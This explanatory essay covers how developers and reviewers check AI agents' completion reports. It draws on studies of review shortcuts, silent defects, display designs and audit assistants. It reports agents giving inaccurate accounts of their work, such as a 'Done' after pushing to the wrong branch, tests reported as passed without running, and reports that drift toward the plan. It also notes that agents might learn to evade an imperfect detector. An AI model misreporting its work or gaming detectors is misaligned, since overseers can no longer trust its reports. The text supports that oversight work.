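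A log without a visible check doesn't prove that a result is wrong, especially when the model can work out the answer itself. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents had a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. A model might receive 29, continue with the correct value of 30, and never use the calculator again. An automatic detector would record that the model hadn't verified the result, although it had corrected the error. When people reviewed the detector's verification labels, agreement was poor (kappa = 0.29).

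Some claims can't be verified even with an accurate log. In the silent audio case, a later fix restored the sound by bypassing several components at once, so the log couldn't show whether the component the agent had blamed was at fault.

A log can also be authentic but incomplete. Digital signatures can reveal altered entries, but not events that were never logged. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a fictional firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. To check the claim, an auditor compares the agent's log with a mail server's list of deliveries and another server's list of approvals, neither of which the agent writes.

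For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the approval records for the relevant hour are missing. Zhao rates that email "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record instead of guessing whether a person approved the message.

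## How people review agent reports and what helps them

Reviewers can catch many false claims by comparing a report with the records behind it, but developers who use agents every day often judge finished work in quicker ways. In experiments, even reviewers who ran extra checks missed errors, often because those checks couldn't have revealed them.

### Four shortcuts that developers use

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They said they had only a shallow understanding of code they hadn't written, and that whenever an agent fixed one problem, they had to look at everything again because the fix might have changed something else.

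They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. Some developers put a lot of effort into agreeing a plan with the agent, then assumed that it had followed the plan. "I just look at the plan," one said.
- They relied on passing tests. One developer found it "easier to review test results" than to read the code. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests.
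- They skimmed. One developer glanced over the names and inputs of each piece of code and read the agent's summary of its changes. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program.
- They deferred to the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed.

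Dhanorkar and colleagues call these "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They argue that agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to follow everything, so developers settle for a review that is good enough. One developer said that examining every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes, letting agents work freely on prototypes but reviewing changes to large existing systems much more strictly.

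The argument explains why developers can't read everything, but it doesn't show that these shortcuts are the best use of their time. The interviews didn't measure how many errors the developers missed. Most of the developers also gave their agents small tasks, where a quick look is less risky than after hours of unsupervised work. The researchers leave open which shortcuts are worth keeping.

### What each shortcut lets through

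Each shortcut is weak against a particular type of false claim.

| Shortcut | False claim it can let through | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | The agent did a step that it planned but skipped | The agent reports planned tests as passed without running them |
| Trusting passing tests | The work succeeds under conditions the tests didn't cover | A plugin starts with a stand-in program but hangs in the real one |
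| Skimming | A real edit has an effect that it doesn't have | A new search limit that another part of the program overrides |
| Deferring to the agent | A technical explanation is correct | The agent blames one component for silent audio without ruling out others |

Relying on the plan is especially risky because when agents depart from it, their reports tend to describe something closer to the plan than what they actually did. The report may then match the plan even though the work does not.

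Yang and colleagues describe the search limit case. An agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000, then told the developer to refresh the page and search again to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the page's search requests still set the limit to 100, which overrode the new default. A reviewer skimming the changes would have seen the new number and had no reason to doubt the report.

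Agreement between two agents is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if the same misleading file causes all their errors, both will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as one agent alone.

### Reviewers who checked and still missed the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work when nothing appears to be wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, a fault that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

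Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). They had usually done some checking themselves, and the table shows how far that checking went.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
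| Fixed the defect as a result | 26 |

Participants fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases (65%) when they checked a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of 31 (6%) when they didn't. Many of the other checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

One task shows why the choice of check matters. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges might not have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

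Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. The longer average includes time spent repairing the defect, so spending five more minutes on the other tasks might not have helped.

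Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also improved after seeing their results from the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They ran extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but got better at recognising a defect when the evidence showed one. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

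A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

The 39% success rate isn't an estimate for real projects, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Participants also judged code, not a completion report. The most useful finding for reviewers is that participants often chose a check that couldn't reveal the problem.

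### Displays that make an agent's work easier to review

Reviewers may also pay less attention as a task goes on. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers were most engaged during planning. While the agent worked, two looked around the room, and another made a remark about the amount of text that became the study's title.

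At the end, the four participants looked mainly at the Excel file and didn't change the code. None could later say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. A study of four people doing one task can't show that attention usually falls. Someone can also forget the number of functions without having missed a fault.

A clearer display might help people who won't read everything. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried to design one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots.

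In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a summary with citations, and 65% when given a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, much like the developers who relied on the plan.

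For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how many errors participants caught, as inferred from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
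| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new display but didn't catch more of them. The small rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original display. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer. That result is based on only 11 missed errors per display, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

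The checklist also had a weakness that a real product could share. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. The ticks gave reviewers no evidence beyond the agent's claim, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that they may have increased people's confidence.

Designers can also require people to question an agent's plan before continuing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants had to examine the assumptions behind at least one step of an AI-written plan, and on average examined several. This suggests that people will take such prompts seriously. But the participants in the silent-defect study were active too, so high engagement doesn't show that people will find errors.

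### Expert reviewers with an audit assistant

Queen and colleagues tested a more powerful aid. They planted 36 errors in a research paper generated from their agent's work and asked eight machine-learning researchers to review it within an hour. They had removed the most obvious errors beforehand.

Four reviewers, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records of the agent's work and an AI assistant that could search those records and answer questions about them.

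| | Paper and code | With records and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found, per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers without the assistant found one planted error between them. The difference is large, but the study was very small. The comparison group also couldn't use any AI tools, so the benefit may have come from having an assistant, from having the records, or from both. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same AI tool and only one group the records.

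Even with the assistant, reviewers found only about a tenth of the planted errors. They also had to judge its answers. When the assistant flagged a statistical error, one reviewer pointed to contrary evidence in a figure, and the assistant withdrew the claim. A reviewer who deferred to it would have reported an error that didn't exist.

### A routine for checking a report

These findings favour a few well-chosen checks over a quick look at everything. A reviewer can choose them in three steps:

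1. Pick the claims on which the decision depends. If the decision is whether to release a new version, a claim about what that version contains matters more than a count of edited files.
2. For each claim, ask what record would settle it. The record should look different if the claim is false.
3. Check that record, after noting what it should show. In five of the silent-defect tasks, people produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it. Deciding in advance that the balance should be zero makes a wrong balance harder to overlook.

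Yang and colleagues propose questions for the second step, based on the errors they found in agents' reports.

| What the report claims | What to ask before accepting it |
|---|---|
| The task is complete or the feature works | Which required results has a check established, and under what conditions? |
| A count, an action or a clean check | What does the full record show, including any warnings? |
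| A result for a particular file or version | Does the evidence belong to that file or version? |
| A cause or a technical rule | What supports it, and what rules out the alternatives? |

They recommend making such checks routine, because false claims are common, and checking more thoroughly when an error would do more harm to the decision. The work may still be usable if a report gives the wrong number of edited files, but a team may leave a fault in place if the report wrongly says that a fix is in the released version.

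### The pull request that hadn't changed

For example, the agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" pushed its work to a new branch in the main project instead of the branch in a contributor's fork that the developer's pull request tracked.

Most of the shortcuts would have inclined a reviewer to accept this work. A plan to merge, test and push would have matched what the agent did. The tests passed, and anyone skimming the work would have found a real merge.

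The developer had to decide whether the pull request was ready. The word "Done" covered at least four claims, and the developer needed a different record to check each one.

| Claim | Record that settles it | What the record would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent merged the changes | The history of the code | A merge commit, so the claim was true |
| The merged code passed its tests | The test output | 225 passes, so the claim was true |
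| The agent pushed the merged code | The output of the push | A successful push, but to the main project |
| The pull request contains the merged code | The pull request's latest commit | An older commit, so the claim was false |

The decision depends most on the last claim. The 225 passes couldn't show whether it was true, because the result would have been the same wherever the agent sent the code. Neither could the successful push, unless the reviewer also checked its destination. A reviewer could check the claim directly, without reading any code, by opening the pull request and comparing the identifier of its latest commit with that of the agent's merge.

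The developer noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed again, this time to the pull request's branch name, but the pull request still didn't change. The agent later discovered that it had been using the wrong repository and pushed to the contributor's fork. The final check showed the right commit in the pull request and no remaining conflicts.

The same comparison would have exposed both failed attempts. It also helps the developers who complained about reviewing everything again after each fix, because they can repeat the deciding check first and look further only if it passes.

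Once the right commit is in place, the test results matter more, and the reviewer can ask whether the 225 tests cover the code that conflicted.

### A report that names its evidence

Agents could make this routine quicker by reporting their work differently. Yang and colleagues propose that any claim that something is finished or works should state four things. For the pull request, an accurate report could have read as follows, with an invented commit identifier:

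- **Artefact:** merge commit 4e7a1c, on a new branch in the main project.
- **Conditions tested:** 225 tests passed on this commit.
- **Record:** the test output and the output of the push, both linked.
- **Not checked:** whether the pull request now contains this commit.

This report still lists everything the agent achieved, but no longer implies that the pull request is ready. The first line would also have given an attentive reviewer a reason to object, because the branch was supposed to be in the contributor's fork.

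The record should be the relevant output itself, not a description of it. If the agent that reported "All clean" had put Biome's summary line beside the claim, a reviewer could have noticed that the line didn't rule out errors.

The list of unchecked items may be the most valuable part, because a reviewer can't easily notice what a report leaves out. One participant in the display studies preferred the checklist partly because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. This person said the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

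Yang and colleagues suggest the same structure for notes that one agent leaves for another. The notes should separate established results, with their evidence, from checks still to do. Otherwise a later agent may treat an untested result as settled. A correction should name the claim it replaces and be made in every file that repeated the mistake. For example, when one agent miscounted a developer's to-do items, the wrong total also had to be corrected in the project's saved notes.

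An agent can fill in all four lines of the format with false details as easily as it can write "Done". The format helps only if a reviewer follows the links, or if the surrounding software, rather than the agent, fills in facts such as the commit identifier and the test output.

### What careful review costs

A check is worth making when the time it is likely to save exceeds the time it takes:

p × L > t

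Here p is the chance that the claim is false, L is the extra time lost if nobody notices the error until later, and t is the time the check takes. The formula assumes that the check always reveals a false claim. As an invented example, suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false and a late discovery would waste 30 minutes. The expected loss is 3 minutes, so a one-minute check is worthwhile and a five-minute check isn't. If the mistake could expose customers' data, L is far larger and a long check is easy to justify.

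This supports part of the case for shortcuts. A developer who accepts a prototype after a quick look may be making a sensible choice. The danger is that the developer misjudges p because the tests passed or the report sounded thorough.

An agent that is penalised only for false claims may also over-hedge, because it can avoid the penalty by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues give the example of the agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed a chart button. A good correction would keep the claim for the places it had updated and flag the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would be safer for the agent but would hide real progress. A long list of trivial unchecked items would also be unhelpful, because the reviewer could overlook the one that mattered.

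Training an agent against an imperfect detector may also teach it to evade that detector instead of reporting accurately, as Yang and colleagues warn. The agent could raise its score by making more claims of the type the detector misses. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and having people inspect a random sample of the reports that pass.

### Proposals that researchers haven't tried on reviewers

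Yang and colleagues say that their report format's effect on people's decisions is still untested. Their questions for reviewers are also untested proposals, based on past errors. The silent-defect study indirectly supports the three-step routine, since people who checked a relevant risk did much better. But those people chose their own checks, and they may have been better programmers or had easier tasks.

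Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could explain what a passing test establishes and highlight untested requirements. They didn't build or test such a tool.

A trial could compare these ideas by giving reviewers the same finished tasks and randomly assigning each reviewer to review as usual, follow the routine, or follow the routine with reports in the new format. Researchers would mainly measure how much bad work each group accepted, how much good work it rejected and how long its reviews took.

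The researchers should also measure how confident people are when they miss an error, since the new display for Magentic-UI raised that confidence without helping people catch more errors. The trial should include long runs of accurate reports, because reviewers may stop checking carefully after a few successes.
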